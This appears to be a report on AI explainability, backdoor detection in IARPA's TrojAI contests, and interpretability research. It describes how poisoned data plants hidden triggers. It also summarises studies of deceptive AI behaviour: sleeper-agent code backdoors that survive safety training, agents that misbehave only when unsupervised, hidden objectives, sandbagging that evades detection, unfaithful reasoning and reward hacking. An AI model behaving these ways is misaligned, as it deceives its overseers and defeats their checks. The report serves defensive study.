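In this group, the model's explanations made people more likely to agree with right answers and also helped them catch wrong ones. It was the only group to beat the AI, but its members still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

A likely reason for the difference is that a reader can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, whereas checking a written description of a visual pattern means solving much of the puzzle again. If that is right, explanations should help an analyst who can compare them with an intercepted message more than one looking at a blurred radar image. The experiments did not test this directly, and the tasks also used different AI models.

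Other studies mostly agree with the less encouraging results. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. They recommend designs that make users verify the advice. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues tested explanations in a board game and a simulated radiology task. Explanations never reduced automation bias and sometimes increased it, yet they saved time and often improved accuracy. As the formula above shows, accuracy can improve even when automation bias does not fall, if users gain more from accepting good advice than they lose by accepting bad advice.

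Highlighting can make people's decisions worse. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching academic papers to suitable reviewers. Most of the people who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought them helpful, but their decisions were statistically worse than those of people without highlights.

Long written explanations have a similar weakness. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that users tend to believe plausible ones without checking them closely. It proposes showing explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the theory that a sceptical reader will examine them more critically and is also most likely to be rejecting good advice.

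It may be better to give people only some of the decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Cohen and colleagues calculated that a similar rule would have scored 69.5% in their second experiment, better than any of the groups. They applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so it needs a fresh test. In targeting, the rule would also mean that no person reviewed the cases where the AI's confidence was highest, including any it got wrong.

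DARPA's finding that people like explanations has held up well. Its finding that explanations help only when the task is difficult is at best incomplete, because the visual puzzles were very difficult and explanations still did not help. The newer evidence gives little support to its finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. On the logic questions, the language model's explanations raised agreement with right answers by about 27 percentage points and recovery from wrong ones by 20. In the first puzzle experiment, the effect of explanations did not depend significantly on whether the AI was right. The programme's warning about the effort of reading explanations fits only loosely with Romeo and Conti's emphasis on verification, since verifying advice takes even more effort.

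### Useful explanations and faithful ones

None of these experiments can establish that an explanation is faithful. The logic questions show this unusually clearly. People wrote the expert explanations in that study without access to the AI's computation, so they could not have been describing it. Participants still rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5, and their accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher than with no explanation. An explanation can evidently help people answer a question without describing how the machine answered it. The language model's own explanations were more useful, but nobody checked whether they matched its computation.

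Testing a user's mental model comes closer to showing whether an explanation is true. Suppose the tank classifier relies on the sand, but researchers tell one group of users that it relies on the turret and tell another group the truth. If both groups then predict its answers on new photographs from the original sites, the group with the false explanation will do fairly well, because tanks there always stand on sand. Given a photograph of a tank on tarmac, the group that knows about the sand will correctly predict that the classifier answers "truck", while the other group will predict "tank". Such a test can expose a false explanation only if it includes cases in which the true and false explanations lead to different predictions.

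Even if an explanation helped people predict the model's answers better, that would not prove it describes what happens inside the model, because a different mechanism could give the same answers in every case tested. Checking whether the description is right requires causal interpretability, which alters the model's internal parts.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how people behave under pressure. Most of DARPA's participants were unsupervised, and many of the other studies used a single session in which a mistake cost at most a small bonus. An operator who has used a system every day for six months may have learned its weaknesses, or may have stopped checking it. Someone under fire might not read an explanation at all.

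## Contests to find hidden sabotage in trained models

It is hard to check whether an explanation of a model's answer is faithful because usually nobody knows the real reason for the answer. But someone who plants a backdoor in a model knows which feature of the input changes the answer, and can check whether an outsider finds it. IARPA's TrojAI programme ran a series of contests based on this kind of test.

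In IARPA's example of the military patch, a saboteur can plant the backdoor by adding photographs of soldiers wearing the patch to the training data and labelling them "civilian". Training lowers the loss on these photographs as it does on all the others, so the model learns to classify soldiers with the patch as civilians while still recognising other soldiers.

A toy example shows why ordinary tests miss the sabotage. Let *u* be 1 if a person wears fatigues and 0 if not, and let *p* be 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if not. A clean model computes *z* = 2*u* − 1 and classifies the person as a soldier when *z* is positive. The sabotaged model computes *z* = 2*u* − 8*p* − 1. Without the patch, both models give soldiers a score of 1 and civilians −1. A soldier wearing the patch scores −7 on the sabotaged model, which classifies him as a civilian. If no test photograph contains the patch, the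 two models produce identical results.

### How TrojAI worked

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and work began in 2020. It was originally a two-year effort, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). An extension in 2022 added more kinds of models and a second problem, removing a backdoor without ruining the model. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes rounds dated from June 2020 to December 2024.

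The contests simulated the position of a buyer who receives a finished model and cannot see how the supplier trained it. A detector took the model as input and returned a probability that someone had sabotaged it. The programme mostly excluded searching the training data for poisoned examples. It also mostly excluded backdoors built into a network's layout, since a buyer can compare the layout with published designs.

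The organisers trained 19,264 models for the contests and put backdoors in about half. For most rounds they published one set of models with the answers for teams to develop their detectors on, and kept two sets hidden. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software. NIST ran it on machines with no internet connection, which stopped anyone from inspecting the hidden models or adjusting a detector by hand. The Johns Hopkins laboratory was among the partners that built models and analysed the results.

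Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so a team could tune its detector to the hidden test set by watching its score. NIST used a second hidden set to check for this. The organisers published fewer and fewer example models, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first round on large language models.

The first scoring rule penalised confident mistakes heavily. The penalty for giving a sabotaged model a 1% probability of sabotage was twice as large as for giving it 10%. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, and some avoided extreme values. The organisers eventually switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a random sabotaged model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

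### From road signs to language models

The first models classified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background, or sometimes a colour filter over the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. The organisers later used models that locate several objects in a picture. A patch on one zebra could make such a model miss that zebra but still find all the others.

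Other rounds used models that detect malicious files or network traffic, and agents trained by reinforcement learning. One agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, but walked into it after seeing five lava squares in a cross. Since the cross could occur naturally, an attacker would not have to tamper with the agent's sensors. In another simulation, a vehicle drove at an obstacle instead of its target when other objects flanked or followed it. This probably resembles a battlefield more than any other contest example, because an enemy could trigger the backdoor by moving in a certain way.

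The evaluators also looked for a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when a machine behaves well until people can no longer stop it. They gave agents in simple simulations an incentive to behave this way, but none developed the behaviour through ordinary training. The evaluators could easily produce it by training agents on poisoned data. Because these agents were very small, the negative result is weak evidence about more capable systems.

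For text models, the triggers were words or short phrases. The first round on large language models, in April 2024, was too easy. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a sabotaged model given only the word "mercury" would complete the phrase. For a later round, the organisers trained models to answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product. These models wrote new advertisements that suited the question, so there was no fixed text to look for.

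### Weight analysis

A detector can look for a backdoor by examining a model's weights without running the model. For each layer, it calculates statistics such as the largest weight, the average, the spread and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A small classifier learns which combinations of these statistics are associated with sabotage from many models known to be clean or sabotaged, and the detector then applies it to the suspect model.

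The International Computer Science Institute's detector is fast, taking about ten minutes to assess all the models in a round on malicious PDF files. It also works on models that handle text, images or any other kind of data, because it never needs an input.

A team at the University of California, San Diego, used a simpler clue, the weights in a model's final layer. If a trigger makes the model give one answer to every kind of input, the model has to map a much wider range of internal signals to that answer than to the others. In many common designs, the final-layer weights leading to that answer therefore have an unusually large sum. A standard statistical test can check whether one answer's sum is an outlier.

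Comparing individual weights is harder, because two models trained from different random starting points may do the same thing with their units in different orders. One remedy is to sort the weights by size before comparing them. This raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for classifiers of handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one set of traffic sign classifiers. However, sorting discards information about position, which is useful if the models all started from the same pre-trained weights. In a TrojAI round on traffic signs, sorting lowered the AUC for one design from 0.98 to 0.81.

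Weight analysis tends to work less well on larger models. A large network has plenty of spare capacity, so a backdoor can consist of tiny changes to many weights. The method also gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor. It doesn't identify the trigger, so an engineer who doubts the result can't check it by testing the trigger.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers to reconstruct a trigger. It looks for the smallest change that forces many different inputs to produce the same answer. For images, a standard version minimises

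(1/*n*) Σ *L*( *f*( (1 − *m*)·*x*ᵢ + *m*·*d* ), *t* ) + *λ*·|*m*|

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are clean photographs, *f* is the suspect model and *t* is the answer the trigger should force. The pattern *d* is a candidate trigger. The mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 for each point of the picture, which determines how much of the pattern replaces the original there. The loss *L* is small when the model answers *t*. The last term is *λ* times the sum of the mask's values, and it keeps the trigger small.

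The search uses the same kind of small steps as training, but it changes *m* and *d* instead of the model's weights. The detector repeats the search for every possible answer and compares the sizes of the resulting triggers. In the toy example, the score is positive for a soldier without the patch. Making the clean model answer "civilian" requires reducing *u* from 1 to below 0.5. In the sabotaged model, raising *p* from 0 to just above 0.125 is enough, a change a quarter of the size. An answer that is much easier to force than the others is suspicious, and a tester can then try the reconstructed trigger on new photographs.

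Checking a classifier that recognizes 120 kinds of sign takes 120 searches if the trigger works on every sign, but 14,280 if it turns one particular sign into another. A Purdue University team cut scanning time by 62–99% by concentrating on the answers whose triggers were shrinking fastest. For models that locate objects, Reese and colleagues report that existing methods needed an average of 50 hours per model, although the contest allowed only 10 minutes. The Purdue team reduced this to a few hundred seconds.

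Text requires an additional technique because words can't be changed by small amounts. The Purdue team's PICCOLO detector represents an unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, such as 60% "mercury" and 40% "river". It adjusts these probabilities step by step, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words. PICCOLO achieved an AUC of about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models.

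The method assumes that the trigger is small and always looks much the same. A colour filter that changes every pixel in an image violates the first assumption. Several triggers that lead to the same answer can also interfere with the search.

### Scores by type of model

The competing teams supplied the figures below, which are the best AUC for each approach. A dash means that they gave no comparable result.

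| Date of round | Task of the models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 to February 2021 | Classifying traffic signs (four rounds) | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| March 2021 to January 2022 | Text tasks (five rounds) | 0.77 in one round | 0.92–0.95 |
| August 2022 | Locating objects | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classifying traffic signs | 0.99 | 0.86 |
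| December 2022 | Detecting malicious PDF files | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Locating objects, with more varied models | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Crossing a lava grid | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions about a text | 0.97 | – |
| August 2023 | Crossing a randomised lava grid | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Detecting malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detecting botnet traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
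| April 2024 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. The table only partly supports this. Weight analysis did better on the traffic signs of September 2022, and both approaches struggled with botnet traffic, where the models were far smaller than language models.

The last column also makes trigger inversion look better than it is, because it covers only the 17 of 25 detection rounds in which the approach performed acceptably, and some of the methods it includes don't reconstruct a trigger at all. The lava grid detector measures how small changes in what the agent sees affect its choices, and sabotaged agents are less averse to lava. The two perfect scores on language models came from methods that look for memorised text.

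### Unfamiliar models

A detector that works only on models like its training examples would be of little use to a buyer. The two rounds on object detection are a good test for this problem. In the first, which used two network designs and one data set, a simple classifier of model weights had an AUC of 0.96. In the second, with more designs and data sets, the same method scored between 0.51 and 0.56 depending on its settings, hardly better than guessing, apparently because it had learned to recognize sabotage only in a narrow family of models.

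The lava grid detector transferred much better. Without further tuning, it had an AUC of 0.98 on the randomised grids, compared with 0.99 on the original task. The clue it used probably transferred because both tasks punish an agent for entering lava. In another experiment, a detector trained on models with one kind of trigger recognised sabotage with a different trigger at an AUC of up to 0.99, though all the models did the same task, classifying pictures of clothing.

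No detector was easy to adapt from one kind of data to another, such as from images to text. The general idea often carried over, but the teams had to do a lot of new work for each kind. An intelligence agency that buys many kinds of models would therefore need several detectors, and examples of clean and sabotaged models for each one.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

The detectors also found triggers in clean models. If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, a patch of grass may be enough to make the model label an image "cow". The tank classifier that relied on sand had the same defect. Reese and colleagues call these defects natural Trojans and point out that an enemy could exploit them in the same way as planted ones.

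Natural triggers are hard to tell from planted ones by success rate alone. In object detection, patches found in clean models can succeed more than 50% of the time. Reconstructions of planted triggers are often imperfect and may succeed only 50–70% of the time, so the two ranges overlap.

The Purdue team's Ex-Ray method examines what the trigger changes inside the network. It first finds the smallest set of internal units that distinguishes two classes, such as cows and horses. Swapping the values of those units makes the model mistake cows for horses and horses for cows. Ex-Ray then finds the units through which the suspected trigger works. If the two sets mostly overlap, the trigger is probably a concentrated version of a natural difference between the classes, such as grass. Adding this check improved the accuracy of three existing detectors by 2% to 41%.

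In the contest, flagging a natural trigger counted as a false alarm. A commander might not consider it one, because soldiers the model fails to detect are in the same danger whether the defect came from an enemy or from careless photography. Finding natural triggers may prove to be one of the programme's more useful results, since careless data collection is far more common than sabotage.

### Poisoning and detection in language models

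The perfect scores in April 2024 came from a weakness in how the organisers had planted the backdoors. A model trained to produce an exact sentence after a trigger learns that each word of the sentence strongly predicts the next. The Purdue team's BAIT detector uses this to find backdoors without the trigger. It tries every word in the vocabulary as the first word of a hidden sentence, and reports a backdoor if the model continues with near certainty after many unrelated prompts.

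BAIT also achieved an average AUC of 0.98 in a wider experiment on 125 models, most of which the team had trained. The contest's hidden set had only 12 models. If half of them were clean, random guessing would rank them perfectly about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the set is too small to measure error rates reliably. A detector that raised no false alarms on six clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

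BAIT should also have much more trouble with a backdoor that has no fixed response, such as the one that produced advertisements. Reese and colleagues give no score for that round in their table of trigger inversion results. They describe large language models as a "security crisis" and call traditional detection methods obsolete for them. This judgment seems too strong for backdoors with a fixed response, which the teams found easily. It is fairer for triggers that are an idea or the course of a conversation, because they have no particular wording and the number of possible inputs is enormous.

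Their review of other research gives more reason for concern. In one study, poisoning 0.1% of the data for a model's initial training had effects that survived later safety training for three of the four goals tested. An attack that stopped the model from giving useful answers needed only 0.001%. Even that share can be a lot of text, such as ten million words in a collection of a trillion.

Another study trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models against their own bad responses sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models. Passing safety tests is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

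Models that act on their own allow another kind of trigger. In one demonstration, a sabotaged agent misbehaved only when it concluded that no person was supervising it. Such a trigger contains no small patch or phrase for trigger inversion to find.

Some newer defences ask the model to reason step by step and then check whether the reasoning supports the answer, on the theory that a backdoor links the trigger directly to the answer. Others have several agents check one another's reasoning. These methods work without access to the weights, which matters to agencies that rent commercial models. However, they depend on the written reasoning accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer.

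### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away every suspect model would be expensive, so in 2024 the organisers added contests to repair them. They scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (*A* − *A*′)/*A* × *Q*′/*Q*

Here *A* and *A*′ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and *Q* and *Q*′ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after it. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 90% to 18% and the model's accuracy from 95% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For clean models the first factor is 1, so the score reflects only the repair's effect on accuracy.

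In the image round, removing suspicious weights achieved a fidelity of 0.52. SRI International did much better by adding a second network that monitors the first one's internal activity and corrects it when an input looks poisoned. Reese and colleagues give this method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The corrected models were right on at least 96% of ordinary pictures. But the method leaves the backdoor in the original weights, so the model is safe only while the second network is working.

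The results for language models were poor. On a leaderboard from December 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the trigger still worked 66% of the time after the repair. The published averages imply that 12 of the 21 hidden models were sabotaged and 9 were clean. An entry that changed nothing would have averaged 0.43, only slightly below the best entry, because it would have scored 0 on the sabotaged models and 1 on the clean ones.

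One team reduced the trigger's success to about 40%, but the repaired models scored only 25% on a general knowledge test with four possible answers per question, which is no better than guessing. Even when a repair seems to work, nobody can be sure that the backdoor is gone, and Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved scientific problem.

### From a contest score to a real warning

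About half of the contest models were sabotaged. The proportion among models that agencies buy is unknown but presumably far smaller. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently appearing outside research, and TrojAI methods found no coordinated attacks when applied to models from public collections.

Suppose an agency screens 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 is sabotaged. Its detector catches 95% of the sabotaged models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

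| | Sabotaged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Passed | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or about 2%, are sabotaged. In general, if *π* is the share of models that are sabotaged, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model is sabotaged is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*a*)

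If half the models were sabotaged, as in the contest, the same detector would be correct for about 95% of the models it flagged. If counter-intelligence officers already had good reason to think that one in ten of a supplier's models was sabotaged, the figure would be 68%. The detector is therefore much more useful for following up a suspicion than for screening every model. A pass also lowers the chance of sabotage, from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000.

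Running a second detector on the flagged models would raise the 2% to about 27% if it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. The mistakes would probably be related, because a strong natural trigger could fool both detectors.

For at least half of the flagged models to be sabotaged, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take a test on about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. The largest hidden test set in TrojAI had 504 models, of which about 250 were clean. With no false alarms on those, the test would have shown, at the same confidence, only that the rate was below 1.2%.

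The clean models in the contest were also unusually accurate. The organisers held back 28,235 other models, some of them surplus and some rejected because they missed the required accuracy or their trigger didn't work well enough. *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the public catalogue entry for these models, warns that they may be poorly trained. Teams already had trouble with false alarms caused by ordinary classification errors. A real collection of models would contain more of these errors, so it would probably produce more false alarms than the contest did.

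Contests with planted backdoors are still much better evidence than a developer's own demonstration, because the organisers knew which models had backdoors, the teams could not see the models held back for testing, and weak methods failed in public. The results show that software can detect some planted backdoors. They cannot show how often it would catch a real saboteur, who would choose triggers the organisers had not thought of and might design the backdoor to avoid known detectors.

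An agency warned that a model may be sabotaged should ask for the reconstructed trigger and test it. If the trigger is a patch, testers can print it, put it on a soldier's uniform and photograph him in different places. If the classifier then labels him a civilian, the agency has a good reason to reject the model, even if it never learns whether anyone planted the defect.

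## Studies of the internal workings of large models

Unlike TrojAI's organisers, researchers who study why a large language model misread an intercepted message do not know the answer in advance. They have to find it by examining the model's internal computation or testing its responses. AI Forge, a programme DARPA publicly launched in June 2026, is meant to fund such work at American universities.

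### AI Forge

DARPA developed the programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds university research, and with help from CAISI. The programme carries out a recommendation of the AI Action Plan. At a workshop in January 2026, eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies agreed on the problems to study. The resulting list, DARPA's *AI Forge*, contains 15 research questions, five each on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. AI control means building systems that reliably do what people intend. Adversarial robustness means resistance to deliberate attacks, including the backdoors that TrojAI looked for.

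In June DARPA issued *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for universities to describe their expertise, with one response allowed from each. The request mentions several awards a year, of $750,000 to $3 million or more, for projects lasting up to a year. DARPA received nearly 130 responses in three weeks. These were expressions of interest, not applications for funding, so they show that universities want to take part but not how many have a promising idea.

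The first round of funding was less generous. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, gives a limit of $1.5 million per project, including overheads but not cloud computing. Each university could submit only one five-page abstract on one question, so an interpretability group might have to compete with colleagues at the same university who study something else. A council of government sponsors invites the best teams to present their ideas and chooses the winners, who have 12 months to produce results. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval.

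The programme's total budget appears to be small. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reproduces a Pentagon release that puts AI Forge at $40 million, without specifying a period. That would pay for at most 26 projects at the first-round funding limit, and fewer after management costs. If a third of them concerned interpretability, that would be eight or nine projects. The $40 million is less than 0.1% of the $46 billion the Pentagon requested for AI computing infrastructure.

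It is unclear whether any team has received money yet. GovSignals' *AI Forge* reports that the first round has closed but names no winners. The company's description listed no active projects or published results, though it seems to predate the second round. AI Forge is therefore evidence of what DARPA considers important, but it has not yet produced public evidence about how any model works.

### Reading and changing a model's internal state

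DARPA's first interpretability question is how to identify the internal mechanisms that cause a decision, well enough to predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress. The agency objects that many current methods show only that some feature correlates with the output.

A network's weights stay fixed after training, but each input produces its own intermediate numbers, called activations. A large language model has thousands of activations at each layer for every word or part of a word. Researchers can read or change these numbers. A variant of the tank classifier with only two units in its middle layer is enough to show the main methods.

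As before, *s* is the outline (+1 for a tank, −1 for a truck) and *g* is the ground (+1 for sand, −1 for tarmac). The two units compute *h*₁ = *g* + *s* and *h*₂ = *g* − *s*. The classifier adds them to get *z* and answers "tank" if *z* is positive. (To keep the arithmetic short, this network does not replace negative sums with zero.)

| Photograph | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *z* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
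| Tank outline on sand | 2 | 0 | 2 | Tank |
| Truck outline on sand | 0 | 2 | 2 | Tank |
| Tank outline on tarmac | 0 | −2 | −2 | Truck |
| Truck outline on tarmac | −2 | 0 | −2 | Truck |

The outline cancels out when the classifier adds the two units, so only the ground affects the result. Looking at either unit alone would not reveal this, because each responds as strongly to the outline as to the ground.

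A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. Here a probe can calculate *h*₁ − *h*₂ = 2*s* and identify the outline correctly every time. The network contains this information but does not use it. The outline also agrees with the answer in 80% of photographs from the original two sites. A researcher who only recorded activations would find an accurate outline signal strongly correlated with the answer, and could easily conclude that the classifier recognised tanks by their shape.

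Activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs, would correct the mistake. The tank outline on sand has activations (2, 0), so its ground signal *h*₁ + *h*₂ and its outline signal *h*₁ − *h*₂ are both 2. Replacing the ground signal with the −2 from a photograph on tarmac, while keeping the outline signal, changes the activations to (0, −2), and the answer becomes "truck". Replacing only the outline signal with the −2 from a truck on sand gives (0, 2), and the answer is still "tank". The two swaps show that the ground, rather than the outline, caused the answer.

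Some swaps are hard to interpret. Copying only the first unit from the tarmac photograph gives (0, 0), a state that no photograph in the table produces. A large model may behave strangely in such artificial states, so researchers might learn little from them about its normal behaviour. A swap that changes nothing can also be misleading. If a model has two routes to the same answer, blocking either one may have no effect even though the model uses both.

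Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. For a tank on tarmac, adding 1.5 to both units raises *z* from −2 to 1 and changes the answer to "tank". Adding 1.5 to the first unit and subtracting it from the second changes only the outline signal and leaves *z* at −2. A successful experiment proves that the pattern can control the answer, but not that it normally does, especially if the researchers had to add far more of it than ever occurs naturally.

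All three methods require researchers to have some idea of what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find the patterns for them. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations *h* as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, by minimising

|*h* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ|² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ, which cannot be negative, is the strength of pattern *i*, and every pattern has length 1. The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises using many patterns at once. Researchers name a pattern, for example "sand", by looking at the inputs in which it is strong.

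The patterns may not correspond to anything the model treats as a unit. If the autoencoder describes (2, 0) with separate patterns for sand and a tank outline, each needs a strength of about 1.41, so the penalty is 2.83*λ*. A single pattern for "tank outline on sand" has a strength of 2 and a penalty of 2*λ*, so an autoencoder with room for four patterns will tend to learn one for each row of the table. Removing the pattern "tank outline on sand" would lower the score from 2 to 0, and a researcher might report that this pattern caused the answer without noticing that one of the two features in its name was irrelevant.

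### Results from real language models

The same kind of experiment sometimes works on much larger networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to study the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model completed it with "Austin". Patterns associated with Texas were active inside the model before it produced this answer. When the researchers replaced them with patterns for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good causal evidence that the model identified the state first and did not simply associate Dallas with Austin.

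However, the researchers got a satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they traced much of the computation through a simplified substitute for the model. Scientists can choose to publish the examples that worked, but an officer investigating why a system misidentified an ambulance has to explain that particular decision, and might well fail with similar methods.

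In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether such tools could help an investigator who didn't know what was wrong with a model. Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the software that graded its answers, and to conceal this. One of these errors was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even when it was unsuitable. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the hidden objective. They had its weights and training data, while the unsuccessful team could only send it messages. The successful teams combined sparse autoencoders with searches of the training data and questions to the model, so the contest shows that access helped but not how much interpretability contributed.

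In other tests, sparse autoencoders have been disappointing. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful requests. Ordinary probes did better, particularly on kinds of request that had not appeared in training, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two methods on 113 data sets, including ones with few examples or many wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoders.

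Wu, Arora and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, found in *AxBench* (2025) that telling a model in words what to write about worked better than any method they tried for steering it by altering its activations. This result matters more for controlling a model than for discovering why it gave an answer, since an instruction that changes the answer doesn't reveal what produced the original one.

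Probes can be useful even when they don't identify a cause. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to recognise deception in an openly available model with 70 billion weights. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), they set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, and the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. Because of false alarms, such a probe, like TrojAI's detectors, would be more useful for deciding which responses a person should check first than for proving that any one of them was deceptive.

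Government researchers have not produced a dependable detector either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, describes how the UK AI Security Institute trained some models to underperform deliberately on certain tasks and asked a separate team to identify them, which the team could not do reliably. Methods based on the models' activations showed some promise but raised too many false alarms, and some models evaded detection in purely behavioural tests by convincingly imitating a weaker model.

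### Failures after a long sequence of steps

DARPA's second question concerns systems that fail only after many interactions, when investigators cannot see inside the model. The original mistake, such as a misread message or a slow drift in behaviour, may occur long before anything visibly goes wrong. DARPA wants tools that keep verifiable records of what happened and identify causes that investigators can test.

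One way to find the step that led to a failure is to replay the task from different points. Suppose an AI system takes 200 steps to plan a convoy and sends the fuel to the wrong base, and the software saved everything the system could see before each step. Investigators restart it 50 times from step 100, and it makes the mistake 45 times. When they restart it 50 times from step 50, it makes the mistake only five times. Something between steps 50 and 100 made the failure likely. By halving the interval each time, they can find the step in eight rounds, or 400 replays, compared with 10,000 for testing every step.

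Investigators discover that at step 73 the system copied an outdated map into its notes. If they correct the map and the failure rate drops from 90% to 10%, they have good evidence of the cause without having examined any activations. They still don't know why the system used the old map instead of a newer one.

The shortcut works only if the risk jumps at one point. If it rises by half a percentage point at each step, there is no decisive moment. Two early mistakes might also be harmless separately but disastrous together. An exact replay requires every message and sensor reading, which a damaged vehicle may have lost. Even with complete records, investigators would have to guess how the enemy would have responded if the system had acted differently.

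### Automated explanation

Expert analysis of individual decisions takes too long for an organisation that relies on thousands of them a day. DARPA's third question is therefore how to generate explanations automatically for different users, and for images, audio and other sensor data as well as text. DARPA warns that automated explanations could read well but misrepresent how the system reached its decision, and wants them checked continuously.

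In an early experiment at OpenAI, reported in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4 text that activated a unit in an older model, GPT-2, and had it write a short description of what the unit responded to. To check the description, they had GPT-4 use it alone to predict the unit's activations on other text, then compared the predictions with the real values. They did this for all 307,200 units they studied, which would have taken people years.

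Just over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect match. Today's better models would presumably write better descriptions. But even a perfect score would show only what a unit responds to. In the two-unit tank classifier, an automated system could describe the outline signal perfectly even though that signal has no influence on the answer.

### The written reasoning of AI agents

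An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as search engines and keeping notes. DARPA's fourth question is how to explain why an agent took a sequence of actions, including how it formed its goals, made plans and changed its notes. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators a convenient source of evidence, though it may not be reliable.

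Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers and how it described doing so. The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had probably learned to describe this method from people's explanations of arithmetic, and separately learned a way of getting the answer.

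*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how often a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the change. The hint was mentioned in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of such cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. An intelligence analyst who relied on the reasoning to learn why a model reached its judgement would usually have missed the hint's influence.

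OpenAI obtained a much more encouraging result with coding tasks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat, for example by making a program exit before it could fail the tests. A second model that read the first model's reasoning caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions.

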